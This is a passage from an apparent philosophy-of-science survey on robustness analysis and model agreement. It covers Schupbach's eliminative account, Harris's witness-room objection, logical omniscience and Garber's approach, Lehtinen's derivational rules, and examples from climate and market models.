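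A set of false assumptions can sometimes cover all the possibilities together. Fuller and Schulz (2021), in *Idealizations and Partitions*, give the example of models of ocean waves that each assume a sea floor of constant depth. Every such model is false, because real oceans vary in depth. But if the models include every depth in the ocean and all yield R, Fuller and Schulz say that the modeller has discharged the assumptions "holistically", without finding a true one. This could work for wave speed. By the usual formula, a wave 100 metres long travels at about 12.5 metres per second whether the water is 100 metres deep or 10,000. In water 5 metres deep it travels at only about 7, so the result would not hold in the shallows near a beach.

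This answers Odenbaugh's dilemma for such cases, since the replacements are all idealizations but the set still removes the worry about depth. Fuller and Schulz acknowledge that it works only sometimes. If changes in depth affect the waves, for instance, a set of flat sea floors leaves out something that matters, however many depths it includes. The modeller also needs evidence about the range to cover. Predator–prey models with every possible value of c would not agree on whether poison increases the prey. The ecologist could get agreement by keeping only the models with c below a, but would need observations of the predators to justify leaving out the rest.

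## Agreement as a way to rule out rival explanations

When a modeller replaces a false assumption and still derives R, this rules out one possible explanation of the earlier result, that R needed the old assumption. Schupbach bases a general account of robustness analysis on this kind of elimination and applies it to both experiments and models. He rejects definitions of diversity that rely on independence and asks instead which rival explanations a new test could have favoured.

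### From pollen to the Sphinx

In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains moving in water under his microscope. He concluded that currents and evaporation were not responsible. The grains, from *Clarkia pulchella*, were unusually large and cylindrical, so he suspected that their shape made them move. But pollen of other shapes, from other plants, moved too. The cause might still have been a sexual drive in pollen or a vital force in living matter, so Brown tested powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, and their particles also moved. Over the following decades, physicists changed the liquid, the container and the lighting, and the motion continued.

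Einstein proposed in 1905 that molecules of the liquid knock the grains around. Perrin cited the long series of experiments as evidence that the cause lay inside the liquid. Brown's first observation, that pollen grains moved, fits Einstein's explanation, but it fits a sexual drive in pollen equally well. The movement of minerals helped distinguish between the explanations, because minerals should have stayed still if pollen or living matter were responsible. A hundredth species of pollen would have added very little, since anyone who believed in the sexual drive would have expected it to move.

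An experiment with powdered rock in water is very similar to one with pollen in water. Schupbach concludes that tests can be similar overall, as long as they differ in a respect that matters to a rival explanation.

Such a test can also count against a finding. Early electron micrographs of bacteria showed bag-shaped membranes, which biologists named mesosomes. Later experiments showed that the membranes appeared only with certain preparation methods, and biologists concluded that these methods had created them.

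### Five conditions

Let H be the explanation that a scientist hopes to confirm and H′ a rival. A new way of detecting the result R is explanatorily discriminating if H would explain getting R that way well, and H′ would explain failing to get R well. Schupbach then counts several ways of detecting R as diverse, relative to H and its rivals, to the extent that one can order them so that each discriminates between H and some rival that the earlier ones had not ruled out.

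To make "explains well" precise, he uses a measure that he developed with Jan Sprenger in 2011. The power of H to explain E is

ε(E, H) = [Pr(H | E) − Pr(H | not-E)] / [Pr(H | E) + Pr(H | not-E)]

The measure equals 1 if H makes E certain, 0 if H doesn't change the probability of E, and −1 if H rules E out. To measure explanatory power given a further claim, one also conditions all four probabilities on that claim.

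A new detection of R supports H, on this account, when five conditions hold:

1. **Past detections.** The scientist has already obtained R in one or more ways. E stands for all these detections together, R1 & … & Rn−1.
2. **Success.** H and H′ each explain those detections to some degree: ε(E, H) > 0 and ε(E, H′) > 0.
3. **Competition.** Either H and H′ cannot both be true, so that Pr(H & H′) = 0, or H no longer helps to explain E once one accepts H′, so that ε(E, H | H′) ≤ 0.
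4. **Discrimination.** Given E, H strongly explains getting R in the new way, and H′ strongly explains not getting it: ε(Rn, H | E) ≈ 1 and ε(not-Rn, H′ | E) ≈ 1.
5. **New detection.** The scientist tries the new way and gets R, so Rn is true.

The third condition has two parts because rivals need not contradict each other. A car may have both a flat battery and an empty tank, but a driver who finds that the battery is flat no longer has much reason to suspect the tank. Similarly, molecules and a vital force could both have moved Brown's pollen. Suppose a physicist assigns a probability of 0.5 to the vital force, and assigns molecular motion a probability of 0.1 if there is a vital force and 0.6 if there is not. The probability of molecular motion is then 0.35. An experiment that eliminates the vital force raises that probability to 0.6, before counting any direct support from the new result.

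### A second model without the suspect assumption

For models, detecting R means deriving it. Suppose a model with core C and auxiliary A1 yields R. The modeller considers the hypothesis H that the core drives the result and the hypothesis H′ that A1 does. The remaining probability covers every other explanation, such as another auxiliary. The modeller then builds a second model without A1.

| What drives R | Probability after the first model | Chance that the second model yields R | Probability if it does | Probability if it does not |
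|---|---|---|---|---|
| The core (H) | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.03 |
| A1 (H′) | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| Something else | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

The overall probability that the second model yields R is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.435. If it does, the probability of H rises from 0.3 to 0.285/0.435, or about 0.66. The modeller took a real risk by running the second model, because the probability of H would have fallen to about 0.03 if the model had failed to yield R.

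On Schupbach's measure, H explains success with a power of 0.92, and H′ explains failure with a power of 0.75. His proof assumes that both values are close to 1, in which case the second model eliminates H′ almost completely. With O for the other explanations, the result is then

Pr(H | E & Rn) ≈ Pr(H | E) / [Pr(H | E) + Pr(O | E) × Pr(Rn | O & E)]

and H would reach 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75.

Eliminating a rival raises the probability of H more when the rival was more probable, which Schupbach calls "spoils to the victor". Suppose that a new model eliminates one rival completely and that every other explanation makes R certain. If H has a probability of 0.3, eliminating a rival with a probability of 0.5 would raise it to 0.6, but eliminating one with a probability of 0.05 would raise it only to 0.32.

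### From the models to the world

In this example, H is about the models, not the world. Varying gravity and the launch angle in the thrown-ball models rules out both as explanations of the constant return speed. The modeller would rightly conclude that the speed depends on what the models share, but real balls still come back slower than they were thrown.

Schupbach partly allows for this. In the predator–prey case, he says the Volterra principle explains a model's behaviour together with the hypothesis that the model represents real populations accurately. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts Schupbach's account for Brown's experiments but argues that no such hypothesis will work for models whose assumptions contradict each other.

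Molecules really do push pollen around, so the hypothesis that Perrin wanted to confirm explains what Brown saw. But suppose that two models of an epidemic both imply that some intervention would eradicate the disease. Even if the intervention would succeed, that fact alone does not explain why the equations imply it. Harris therefore looks for a hypothesis that would explain the models' results and whose confirmation would also confirm R as a claim about the world. The only candidate she finds has two parts:

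R is true of the target system, and both models are adequate, not by mere luck, for finding out whether R is true.

The reading on a bathroom scale also has a two-part explanation, the person's weight and a working scale.

Harris excludes luck because a bad model can be right by accident. A model may assume that the liver breaks down a drug when the kidneys do, and still predict the right concentration in the blood. Unless someone has reason to think that the choice of organ doesn't affect the prediction, the success is a coincidence. The hypothesis would then combine two unconnected claims, and support for one would not carry over to the other.

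Harris thinks the most plausible rival is that the result R depends on assumption A1, so a model with assumption A2 instead would not yield R. She argues that when A1 and A2 are incompatible, a modeller can never have both a credible target hypothesis and a credible rival that predicts the models will disagree.

### Two rooms of witnesses

Her argument uses a murder investigation in which the investigator knows that at most one person in Room A saw the murder. If two people there name the same suspect, the hypothesis that this suspect is guilty and that both people saw the murder has a probability of zero, so on Schupbach's account their agreement cannot confirm it. A modeller who thinks that at most one of two incompatible models can be adequate except by luck is in the same position.

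In Room B, either everyone saw the murder or nobody did, and they have all committed to the same answer. Both people may be witnesses, but no rival hypothesis predicts that the second will disagree with the first. A modeller is in the same position if she thinks the difference between A1 and A2 is irrelevant. She can believe that both models are adequate, but she already expects them to agree.

Agreement in Room A can nevertheless be excellent evidence. Suppose that there are five equally likely suspects and four people in each room. In Room A, exactly one person is a witness, who tells the truth, while the others guess independently. In Room B, there is an even chance that everyone is a truthful witness, and otherwise they all give the same random guess. If everyone questioned so far has named the same suspect, the probability that this suspect is guilty is:

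| People questioned | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

In Room A the probability rises with every answer because the witness is more likely to have spoken. Harris concludes that in such cases agreement matters, whatever the reason for it. Applied to models instead of people, this is the earlier inequality, in which R is at least as probable as the claim that one of the models is adequate.

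This argument has the same weakness. The investigator needs grounds for thinking that the room contains a witness. If the chance of that were only one half, four matching answers would leave the probability of the suspect's guilt at 0.6 instead of 1. Modellers seldom know how likely it is that their set includes an adequate model, and adding very different models may not help. Harris points out that two broadly similar climate models that treat clouds differently may cover more of the relevant uncertainty than two that differ in many unimportant ways. Harris and Frigg (2022), in *Climate Models and Robustness Analysis*, review several justifications of model agreement, including the explanatory one, and judge that these methods are not yet mature.

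### Not knowing which room it is

Many modellers do not know whether the difference between A1 and A2 matters. Harris compares them to an investigator who does not know whether they are in Room A or Room B. Since Schupbach's account fails in both rooms, Harris concludes that it fails for this investigator too.

A defender of Schupbach could reject that step, because his conditions concern the investigator's own probabilities. An investigator who is unsure which room it is gives some probability to a target hypothesis that is possible only in Room B, and some to disagreement, which is possible only in Room A. Suppose that the two rooms are equally likely and the first person has named a suspect. The target hypothesis is that the suspect is guilty and everyone in the room saw the murder, and it has a probability of 0.25. In Room A, there is an 80 per cent chance that the second person will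 name someone else. If the second person names the same suspect, the probability of the target hypothesis rises to 0.42, and the probability of being in Room A falls from 0.5 to 0.17.

A modeller can reason in the same way. She may give some probability to the hypothesis that both models are adequate and some to the hypothesis that R depends on A1. A second derivation of R then favours the hypothesis that both models are adequate. Harris's dilemma applies only to modellers who are already certain whether the difference matters.

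That answer works for the target hypothesis, but not always for R. Harris assumes that evidence for her two-part hypothesis is also evidence for the part about the world. This holds in the example just given, where the probability of guilt rises from 0.5 to 0.6. But suppose that the people in Room B have only a 5 per cent chance of being witnesses. The second matching answer still raises the probability of the target hypothesis, from 0.025 to 0.04, but the probability of guilt falls from 0.32 to 0.30. This is because the agreement makes it more likely that this is Room B, where people nearly always repeat a shared guess. Models that agree because their differences are trivial could mislead a modeller in the same way, and eliminating H′ would not reveal the problem.

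### Climate sensitivity above 2°C

In *What does robustness teach us in climate science*, Winsberg (2021) argues that an explanatory account like Schupbach's is the best way to understand varied evidence about the climate. Harris tests this claim on an example from Winsberg's 2018 book about equilibrium climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide.

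Suppose a simulation gives a climate sensitivity above 2°C. One explanation is that the real value is above 2°C, and another is that the simulation divides the atmosphere into cells that are too large. Modellers can halve the size of the cells and halve it again. If the result stays the same, cell size becomes a less likely explanation. The result might still come from the way the simulation represents clouds, so Winsberg suggests trying a different representation.

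Finer cells require so much computing power that climate scientists mostly have to work with the resolution they have, so Harris sets cell size aside and concentrates on clouds. Cells are typically 50 to 100 kilometres across, and the processes that form clouds are much smaller. Modellers therefore estimate the effects of clouds from conditions across the whole cell, using simplified equations called a parameterization. Two parameterizations may make incompatible assumptions about the same clouds.

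If at most one of the simulations can be adequate except by luck, the scientist is in Room A, and the hypothesis that both are adequate is impossible. If the difference between them has no bearing on whether sensitivity exceeds 2°C, the scientist is in Room B and expects them to agree anyway. Harris acknowledges that climate scientists are often unsure which room they are in before they see the results, and the defender's answer applies in exactly those cases.

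It is also questionable whether competing parameterizations put the scientist in Room A. As Dethier argued, models with incompatible assumptions can both give accurate reports. When Newtonian physics and general relativity do so, it is not a coincidence, because physicists can show why the two theories differ so little in those cases. Two incompatible descriptions of clouds might likewise both be accurate enough to determine whether climate sensitivity exceeds 2°C, although climate scientists have no comparably simple way to show this.

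Ryan O'Loughlin raised a more practical objection in 2021. As Harris reports it, real climate models differ in resolution, parameterizations and much else at the same time, so comparing them does not isolate any one rival explanation. Brown could change the particles without changing the water, but when models from two research centres agree despite dozens of differences, it is hard to say which rivals have become less likely. Harris agrees but thinks O'Loughlin concedes too much, because she believes the account fails even when only the treatment of clouds changes. If the defender's answer to her is right, O'Loughlin's objection is the more serious of the two for climate science as practised.

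According to Dethier's *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, agreement is a reliable sign of confirmation only when the hypotheses being compared exclude each other, as "above 2°C" and "2°C or below" do. "Above 2°C" and "above 3°C" are compatible, so simulations that all gave 4°C would agree on both.

In *Rebooting Robustness in Climate Science*, Winsberg counts data as well as simulations among the lines of evidence about climate sensitivity. Harris's argument applies only to models. The warming that followed past increases in carbon dioxide depended on the real sensitivity, just as the movement of Brown's grains depended on real molecules.

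### How confidently H must predict the next result

Lehtinen accepts eliminating rivals but objects to the discrimination condition. Schupbach's proof assumes that, given H and the earlier detections, the next detection is almost certain. Lehtinen thinks a modeller could be that confident only if the new model changed assumptions she already considered irrelevant. If she seriously suspected that R depended on A1, she could not be almost sure of deriving R without it. The proof would then cover only trivial cases, in which the modeller learns almost nothing from robustness analysis.

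The table for the second model suggests an answer. The modeller suspected A1 enough to give it a probability of 0.5, and her overall probability of deriving R again was only 0.435. The figure of 0.95 is her probability of deriving R again if H is true. She can therefore be nearly sure of deriving R again if the core drives it, while seriously doubting that the core does.

This answer requires a strong H, that the core yields R whatever replaces A1. Lehtinen reads H as the robust theorem, which is the weaker claim that R follows from the core when other things are equal. Someone could accept that claim and still expect an unfamiliar replacement for A1 to block R, so 0.95 is too high if H is this weak.

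But H gains support whenever it makes the new result more likely than its alternatives do on average, even if it doesn't make that result nearly certain. Here the average for the alternatives is about 0.21. If the probability of the new result given H were 0.6 instead of 0.95, with the other figures unchanged, the second derivation would still raise the probability of H from 0.3 to 0.55. Lehtinen concedes that a proof with a weaker assumption is conceivable.

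Schupbach's measure makes such a proof very short. ε(Rn, H | E) is positive exactly when H is more probable after a success than after a failure, and in that case a success raises the probability of H. Half of the discrimination condition is therefore enough to show that the new detection confirms H. The rival H′ is needed to show where the gain comes from and how large it is. The calculation also assumes that the modeller considered failure possible. For a logically omniscient reasoner, who knows in advance that the second model yields R, the probability of failure is zero and the measure is undefined.

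## Whether a new derivation can count as evidence

In the calculations so far, a modeller's probabilities changed when she worked out what a further model implied, which standard probability theory does not allow. *The epistemic status of derivational robustness* (2025), by the philosopher Brian McLoone with Orzack and Sober, bases an objection on this point. According to Lehtinen, they argue that existing accounts of confirmation by robustness require the modeller to condition on tautologies, and so fail to show that she gains anything.

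Let D be the statement that C and A1 together imply R. If D is true, it is true however real predators and prey behave, because it is a matter of logic. Standard probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1. For any hypothesis H, therefore,

Pr(H | D) = Pr(H & D) / Pr(D) = Pr(H) / 1 = Pr(H)

Because D is a logical truth, H cannot be true while D is false, so Pr(H & D) equals Pr(H). D therefore does not confirm H, whether H is the Volterra principle, the claim that the core is present in the Adriatic, or the robust theorem that connects them. Twenty derivations don't confirm H either, because their conjunction is also a logical truth.

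In 1993, Orzack and Sober had asked what the modeller knows about the truth of her models. The new objection applies whatever she knows.

The argument is valid, but it applies to far more than robustness analysis. Suppose an engineer who knows the loads on a bridge and the strength of its steel calculates that the bridge will collapse. By the same reasoning, the calculation should not change any of the engineer's probabilities. McLoone, Orzack and Sober seem to recognize that this is a feature of the standard theory, since Lehtinen says they explicitly invite non-standard approaches.

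### What Einstein learned about Mercury

The problem comes from the theory's assumption of logical omniscience. Philosophers had already encountered the same problem in a case where nearly everyone agrees that a calculation supported a theory.

The point at which Mercury comes closest to the sun moves slowly around the sun. Nineteenth-century astronomers calculated how much of this movement the other planets cause, which left about 43 arcseconds per century unexplained (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the remainder. The theory implies an extra shift of about 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit, which adds up to about 43 over the roughly 415 orbits Mercury completes in a century.

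However, astronomers had known the figure for decades, so its probability was already close to 1, and conditioning on it could hardly raise the probability of anything. Einstein discovered that his theory implied the figure, but that implication is a logical truth, so for a logically omniscient reasoner it already had a probability of 1 too.

In a 1983 essay, *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, the philosopher Daniel Garber proposed letting a reasoner be unsure whether a theory T entails a piece of evidence E. The statement "T entails E" gets its own probability, which may be less than 1. The reasoner must still respect what the statement means, so anyone certain of both T and "T entails E" must be certain of E.

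Suppose that, before the calculation, a physicist gives a probability of 0.1 to the claim that general relativity implies 43 arcseconds. The theory is false if it implies any other figure, and she would give it a probability of 0.6 if it implies 43. Her probability for the theory is then 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, and the calculation raises it to 0.6. An omniscient reasoner with the same opinions would have started at 0.6.

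The gain is large because astronomers had measured the quantity being calculated, and a different answer would have refuted the theory. But an ecologist who derives the Volterra principle from one more model usually compares that model only with other models.

Philosophers disagree about whether logical omniscience is the right ideal. Smithies (2015), in *Ideal rationality and logical omniscience*, argues that rationality requires it, and that our ordinary judgements about who is rational give us a reason to accept this. Skipper, in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic*, argues that this requirement can conflict with the requirement to proportion one's beliefs to the evidence. Suppose an ecologist proves a result with algebra software and then hears that a bug corrupts half of the software's output. It seems reasonable for her to become less sure of the result, even if her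 proof is sound. If Smithies is right, a modeller who doesn't know what her equations imply falls short of the ideal, and a derivation brings her closer to it, but she still has to decide what to believe while she falls short.

One proposed way to avoid the problem, associated with the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, is to treat logical knowledge as knowledge about language. On this view, someone who follows a proof learns that a certain sentence expresses a truth. That the sentence does so is a contingent fact and can have a probability below 1. Bjerring and Tang (2023) argue in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience* that the strategy fails. Even if it worked, it would not help Levins much, because a fact about sentences has even less bearing on fish than a fact about equations.

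### Lehtinen's two rules

Lehtinen drops the assumption that modellers are omniscient and asks how a derivation should change a modeller's confidence in the link between a component X and the result R. He writes this confidence as the conditional probability of R given X, but interprets it as the probability that X is necessary for deriving R, written here as N(X). The usual definition divides by the probability of X, which would often be zero because the modeller knows that many auxiliaries are false.

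His Derivational Confirmation Rule raises N(X) when the modeller derives R from a set of assumptions that includes X, provided nobody has derived R from that exact set before. His Derivational Disconfirmation Rule lowers N(X), or sets it to zero, when she derives R from a set that does not include X.

In Lehtinen's predator–prey example, C is negative coupling. The other assumptions are that prey cannot take cover (A1), that the predators' growth does not depend on their own density (A2), and that the poison affects both species proportionally (A3). Volterra derived R from C and these three assumptions. Later modellers replaced A1 with A1′, which lets prey take cover, and R still followed.

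| Component | After the derivation with A1 | After the derivation with A1′ |
|---|---|---|
| C, negative coupling | N rises | N rises again |
| A1, prey cannot take cover | N rises | N falls to zero |
| A2, predator growth independent of density | N rises | N rises again |
| A3, poison proportional for both species | N rises | N rises again |

N(C) rises the second time because the modeller has ruled out one assumption that the result might have depended on. N(A2) and N(A3) rise for the same reason, but this does not show that either assumption is necessary. Lehtinen notes that the principle later proved somewhat robust to changes in A2 as well.

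N(X) falls to zero only if X is one of the family's assumptions that modellers have used to derive R. Lehtinen allows a smaller reduction for causes outside the family. Schelling's checkerboard model, for instance, produces segregation from mild preferences, without racist city planning. This makes racist planning somewhat less likely to explain segregation in a real city, but does not rule it out, because mild preferences and racist planning might each be enough to segregate the city.

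Lehtinen adds two preconditions. The modeller must not already know that some single component implies R by itself, since she would then have nothing to find out. She must also have thought that at least one of the auxiliaries she eliminates might be necessary, because N(C) does not rise if she replaces only assumptions she was sure were irrelevant.

The gain also depends on how confident she already was in C. Once the link from C to R is well established, another derivation adds little. Lehtinen mentions Einstein's result as an exceptional case in which a single derivation made a dramatic difference.

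### Green cheese

Adding an irrelevant assumption to a valid derivation leaves it valid. If C, A1, A2 and A3 imply R, then C, A1, A2, A3 and the claim that the moon is made of green cheese also imply R. Nobody has derived R from that exact set before, so adding the claim about the moon would raise N under the confirmation rule alone.

The disconfirmation rule prevents this, because the modeller has already derived R without the cheese. In an appendix, Lehtinen accepts that some readers will want a justification for this rule too, and he adapts one from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz. On Schurz's view, evidence for a conjunction supports one of its parts only if that part is needed to make the evidence likely. The model without the cheese makes R at least as likely as the model with it, so the cheese gets no support.

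The addition might also seem to support C, since the new set includes C. Without some restriction, a modeller could keep increasing her confidence in the core by adding claims about the moon, then Mars, then Jupiter. The precondition about suspected auxiliaries prevents this, because none of these additions eliminates an assumption she had suspected.

### Being necessary and being enough

The confirmation rule is plausible if the modeller thinks a single component is responsible for R. Suppose she gives C a probability of 0.4 of being that component, A1 0.3, A2 0.2 and A3 0.1. When she derives R without A1, she divides A1's 0.3 among the others in proportion to their probabilities, so C rises to 0.57, A2 to 0.29 and A3 to 0.14.

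But R may need several assumptions at once, as a fire needs both fuel and oxygen. An ecologist might think it 80 per cent likely that R needs C and, separately, 30 per cent likely that R needs A1. If she learns that R does not need A1, she may have no reason to change the 80 per cent. The rule therefore depends on her treating the components to some extent as alternatives. Lehtinen remarks that eliminating some components makes the rest look more essential, but this does not show that she should always treat them that way.

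N(C) also differs from the robust theorem, because N(C) concerns whether R needs C, whereas the theorem implies that C is enough for R, other things being equal. The direct way to test whether R needs C is to remove C. For example, when the predation term is removed from the prey equation with a carrying capacity of 50, a poison that kills at a rate of 0.2 cuts the prey from 50 to 40 instead of increasing them. Replacing A1 tests whether C can produce R without A1. Lehtinen could reply that the two questions are connected, because every auxiliary found unnecessary leaves C closer to being enough by itself.

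Self-limitation among predators shows why setting N to zero can mislead. In the earlier table, poison still increased the prey when the strength of self-limitation, c, was 0.05, but reduced the prey when c was 0.2. The derivation with c at 0.05 does not use A2, so N(A2) falls to zero. A2 is unnecessary because self-limitation need not be absent for R to hold, but it must be weak, as it is both under A2 and when c is 0.05.

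For cases like this, Lehtinen says the modeller should list what the two auxiliaries have in common as a separate assumption, so that the rules can apply to it. "Self-limitation is weak" would then remain on the list after A2 was dropped. But a modeller who has tried only 0.05 may not know that weak self-limitation is what the two models have in common, or that it matters.

### Models that match market data

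In *Confirmation by Robustness Analysis*, Casini and Landes (2022) use as evidence the contingent fact that a model's output matches real data, rather than the fact that the model implies a result.

Their example concerns financial markets. Extreme daily price changes are more common than they would be under a bell curve, and large changes tend to follow large changes. Two simulations with varied traders reproduce these patterns, which economic models have trouble doing when all traders have the same rational expectations. In one, by Thomas Lux and Michele Marchesi, traders switch between judging shares by their underlying value and following trends and opinions, much as particles in a fluid change state. In the other, by W. Brian Arthur and colleagues, each trader has a set of forecasting rules, and successful rules replace unsuccessful ones in a process like natural selection.

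Casini and Landes ask whether these simulations support the hypothesis that differences among traders are necessary for the patterns in real markets. They build a Bayesian network, a diagram showing which claims affect the probabilities of others. Each simulation has its own version of the differences among traders and its own auxiliary assumptions, which may or may not resemble reality. If the auxiliary assumptions are independent, each further simulation that matches the real patterns raises the probability of the hypothesis. In one of their illustrations, each match multiplies the odds by 1.2. Without contrary evidence, two matches would raise a probability of 0.2 to 0.26, and ten would raise it to 0.61. A match from a model with identical traders would lower the probability of the hypothesis.

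A match is an empirical fact, but this does not remove the problem entirely, because the price records already exist. Once the records, the program and the method of comparison are fixed, whether the simulated prices match the real ones is a matter of calculation, as it was for Einstein's theory and Mercury's orbit. Casini and Landes point out that economists still debate how to measure the patterns in real prices and how to compare them with simulated ones. So even a reasoner who makes no logical mistakes is left with some uncertainty, though it is mostly about statistics.

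They also argue, against Odenbaugh and Alexandrova, that modellers need not vary the auxiliary assumptions. Even if all the models share these assumptions, the probability of the hypothesis approaches 1 under certain conditions as matching models accumulate. Each model must have its own version of the differences among traders, and a match must be more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, whether or not the shared assumptions resemble reality.

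That last condition is demanding because it excludes any shared flaw that produces a match whether or not the hypothesis is true, such as the one that capped the probability of R in the earlier table of measurements. The thrown-ball models without drag would fail it.

Their most surprising result is that using the same auxiliaries again can support the hypothesis more than changing them. A simplified example shows how. Suppose the hypothesis and the realism of a set of auxiliaries each have a probability of 0.5. With realistic auxiliaries, a model matches a stretch of data with probability 0.9 if the hypothesis is true and 0.3 if it is false. With unrealistic auxiliaries, the chance of a match is the same either way. After matches with two separate stretches of data, the probability of the hypothesis is:

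| Chance of a match with unrealistic auxiliaries | Same auxiliaries both times | Different auxiliaries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.69 |

In the top row, unrealistic auxiliaries rarely produce a match, so two matches suggest that the auxiliaries are realistic and that both matches can be trusted. In the bottom row, unrealistic auxiliaries nearly always produce a match, as they might if someone had designed them to fit the data. Two matches with the same auxiliaries may then both be due to those auxiliaries being unrealistic, so it is better to change the auxiliaries.

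Lehtinen argues that confirmation requires varied auxiliaries because, although repeating an experiment can be worthwhile, deriving R again from the same assumptions adds nothing. He concludes that the new set of assumptions must include at least one auxiliary that is not already known to be irrelevant.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as repetition. When Casini and Landes reuse a model in one of their comparisons, they test it on the second half of a series of observations. This adds new data, as assumed in the table above, and can support a hypothesis without any change of auxiliaries. Lehtinen means repeating a proof, which adds no data. He is nearly right about proofs, but a modeller who is not omniscient can also make mistakes in her algebra. If a second person checks the derivation, she has reason to be more confident in it, even though the assumptions are the same. Under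 Lehtinen's rules, she need not know the result before it is derived, but she is treated as certain of it afterwards.

### From the equations to the animals

Giving up logical omniscience does answer the charge that a derivation can never change a reasonable modeller's beliefs. Ecologists did not know that the Volterra principle would survive a carrying capacity until someone did the algebra, and Garber's approach lets probability theory represent that discovery. An idealized reasoner who already knows every logical consequence is a poor guide to what people should believe when they learn something from a proof.

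But it leaves open which beliefs the proof should change. Lehtinen accepts that his rules alone provide only non-empirical confirmation, because they strengthen the link between C and R in the modeller's mind without adding any observation. He says robustness can add empirical support indirectly, but that "it may never be very strong".

The thrown-ball models show how much beliefs about models can differ from beliefs about the world. By Lehtinen's rules, a modeller who varies gravity and the launch angle should become more confident that the constant return speed depends on the assumptions all her models share, including the absence of air drag. The rules are right, because the result does depend on the absence of drag. But she knows that real air slows balls down, so this dependence is a reason to doubt the models' prediction. If observations supported the shared assumptions, finding such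 a dependence would be a reason to trust the prediction.

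## Evidence that reaches a prediction through shared assumptions

Nobody can yet check a forecast of the temperature in 2100, but observations can support the forecast if they support the assumptions behind it. Lehtinen (2016), in *Allocating confirmation with derivational robustness*, calls this indirect confirmation and takes an example from the philosophers Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin. The theory of continental drift implies that the climate of any piece of land has changed over time. It also implies that lava from different periods solidified with different magnetic alignments, and in the 1950s scientists found such a pattern on the ocean floor. By supporting the theory, the pattern also supported the claim about climates, even though that claim by itself implies nothing about lava.

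Lehtinen replaces the theory with a family of models. He grants Orzack and Sober's point about direct evidence but argues that agreement among the models can help the evidence for one result support another.

### From past temperatures to future ones

In Lehtinen's climate example, the core C is greenhouse forcing, the extra energy that the Earth retains because of added greenhouse gases. The auxiliaries A1 to A5 are simplified descriptions of clouds, ice and so on. R is the rise in global temperature so far, which the thermometer record E supports, and RM is a further rise in the future. There are two models:

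C, A1, A2 and A3 together imply R and RM.
C, A2, A4 and A5 together imply R and RM.

C and A2 are the only assumptions the two models share, which gives the modeller some reason to think that both R and RM depend on them. The thermometer record can then support RM indirectly, by supporting R and, through R, the shared assumptions.

Lehtinen requires both results to be robust. If modellers run the first model only up to the present, it yields R but not RM. RM might then depend on A4 or A5, which R does not need, and the thermometer record would be no evidence for RM. If instead both models yield RM but only the second yields R, R might depend on A4 or A5, and its success might not support C.

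Some invented figures show how the two links combine. Let r be the probability that R depends on C, and s the probability that RM does, and treat the two as independent. Before considering the thermometer record, the modeller gives RM a probability of 0.5. If both results depend on C, the record raises this to 0.9, and otherwise it has no effect. Then

Pr(RM | E) = 0.5 + 0.4 × r × s

| Derivations so far | r | s | Probability of RM given E |
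|---|---|---|---|
| Each result from one model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| R from both models | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.66 |
| R and RM from both models | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.76 |
| R later derived without C | 0 | 0.8 | 0.50 |

In this example, making only R robust helps a little, so Lehtinen's requirement looks slightly too strict. In his 2016 paper, he does allow some indirect support when neither result is robust, but he calls it fragile because a later derivation may break either link.

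The last row shows such a break, where someone leaves out C and still derives R from A1, A2 and A3. This makes R more robust, but R does not need C, so its success no longer supports RM through C, and the probability of RM drops back to 0.5. A2 is still in every model and might carry some support, but only if the modeller has reason to trust it.

### Fourteen models with the same greenhouse effect

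Climate scientists often treat agreement among models as a reason for confidence. Lloyd (2015), in *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue*, cites a survey by Zachary Pirtle and colleagues that found 118 articles in six leading climate journals relying on such agreement. Her own example comes from the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the international body that reviews climate research. The report includes 58 simulations of the twentieth century by 14 models, all of which included greenhouse gases and produced warming late in the century.

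The models share equations for how gases absorb and emit radiation. Sunlight passes through greenhouse gases easily, but the warmed ground emits radiation at longer wavelengths, which the gases partly absorb. Adding more of these gases therefore warms the surface.

Besides agreement among models, Lloyd wants evidence for their shared core, for the assumptions that differ between them, and for their results. For example, the equations for the movement of air and water come from well-tested physics, and measurements of water vapour can support a simplified treatment of clouds. She thinks Levins and his critics, Orzack and Sober, were "talking past one another", because Levins had in mind the evidence for a model's assumptions and they were asking about its predictions.

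Her conclusion concerns the cause of past warming more than the size of future warming. She notes that exposure to the measles virus explains every case of measles but poorly predicts who will fall ill, because only a small percentage of those exposed do. Parker's *Climate Science* (2024) likewise treats the cause of the warming and the future climate as separate questions.

Lehtinen objects that much of Lloyd's evidence would support a single model just as well. Measurements of water vapour support a treatment of clouds whether or not a second model agrees with the first. To isolate what agreement itself contributes, Lehtinen (2017), in *Derivational Robustness and Indirect Confirmation*, distinguishes two effects. Agreement strengthens links in the table above, and it can make more data relevant. Suppose an Australian model correctly gives the surface temperature of the Tasman Sea, and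 a European model correctly gives the extent of Arctic ice. If only the Australian model forecasts global warming, the ice data may have no evident bearing on that forecast. Once the European model yields the same forecast, their bearing on it becomes evident.

Shared assumptions among the models help strengthen the links. Lecture slides by Lloyd (2022) describe the family as "related, not independent, models", and Lehtinen agrees that a shared core is necessary for this effect. He imagines three models that have no assumptions in common but all forecast warming. The data behind each model would still support the forecast, but nobody would know why the models agreed, and their agreement would give no reason to attribute the warming to greenhouse gases.

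### Leaving out the greenhouse gases

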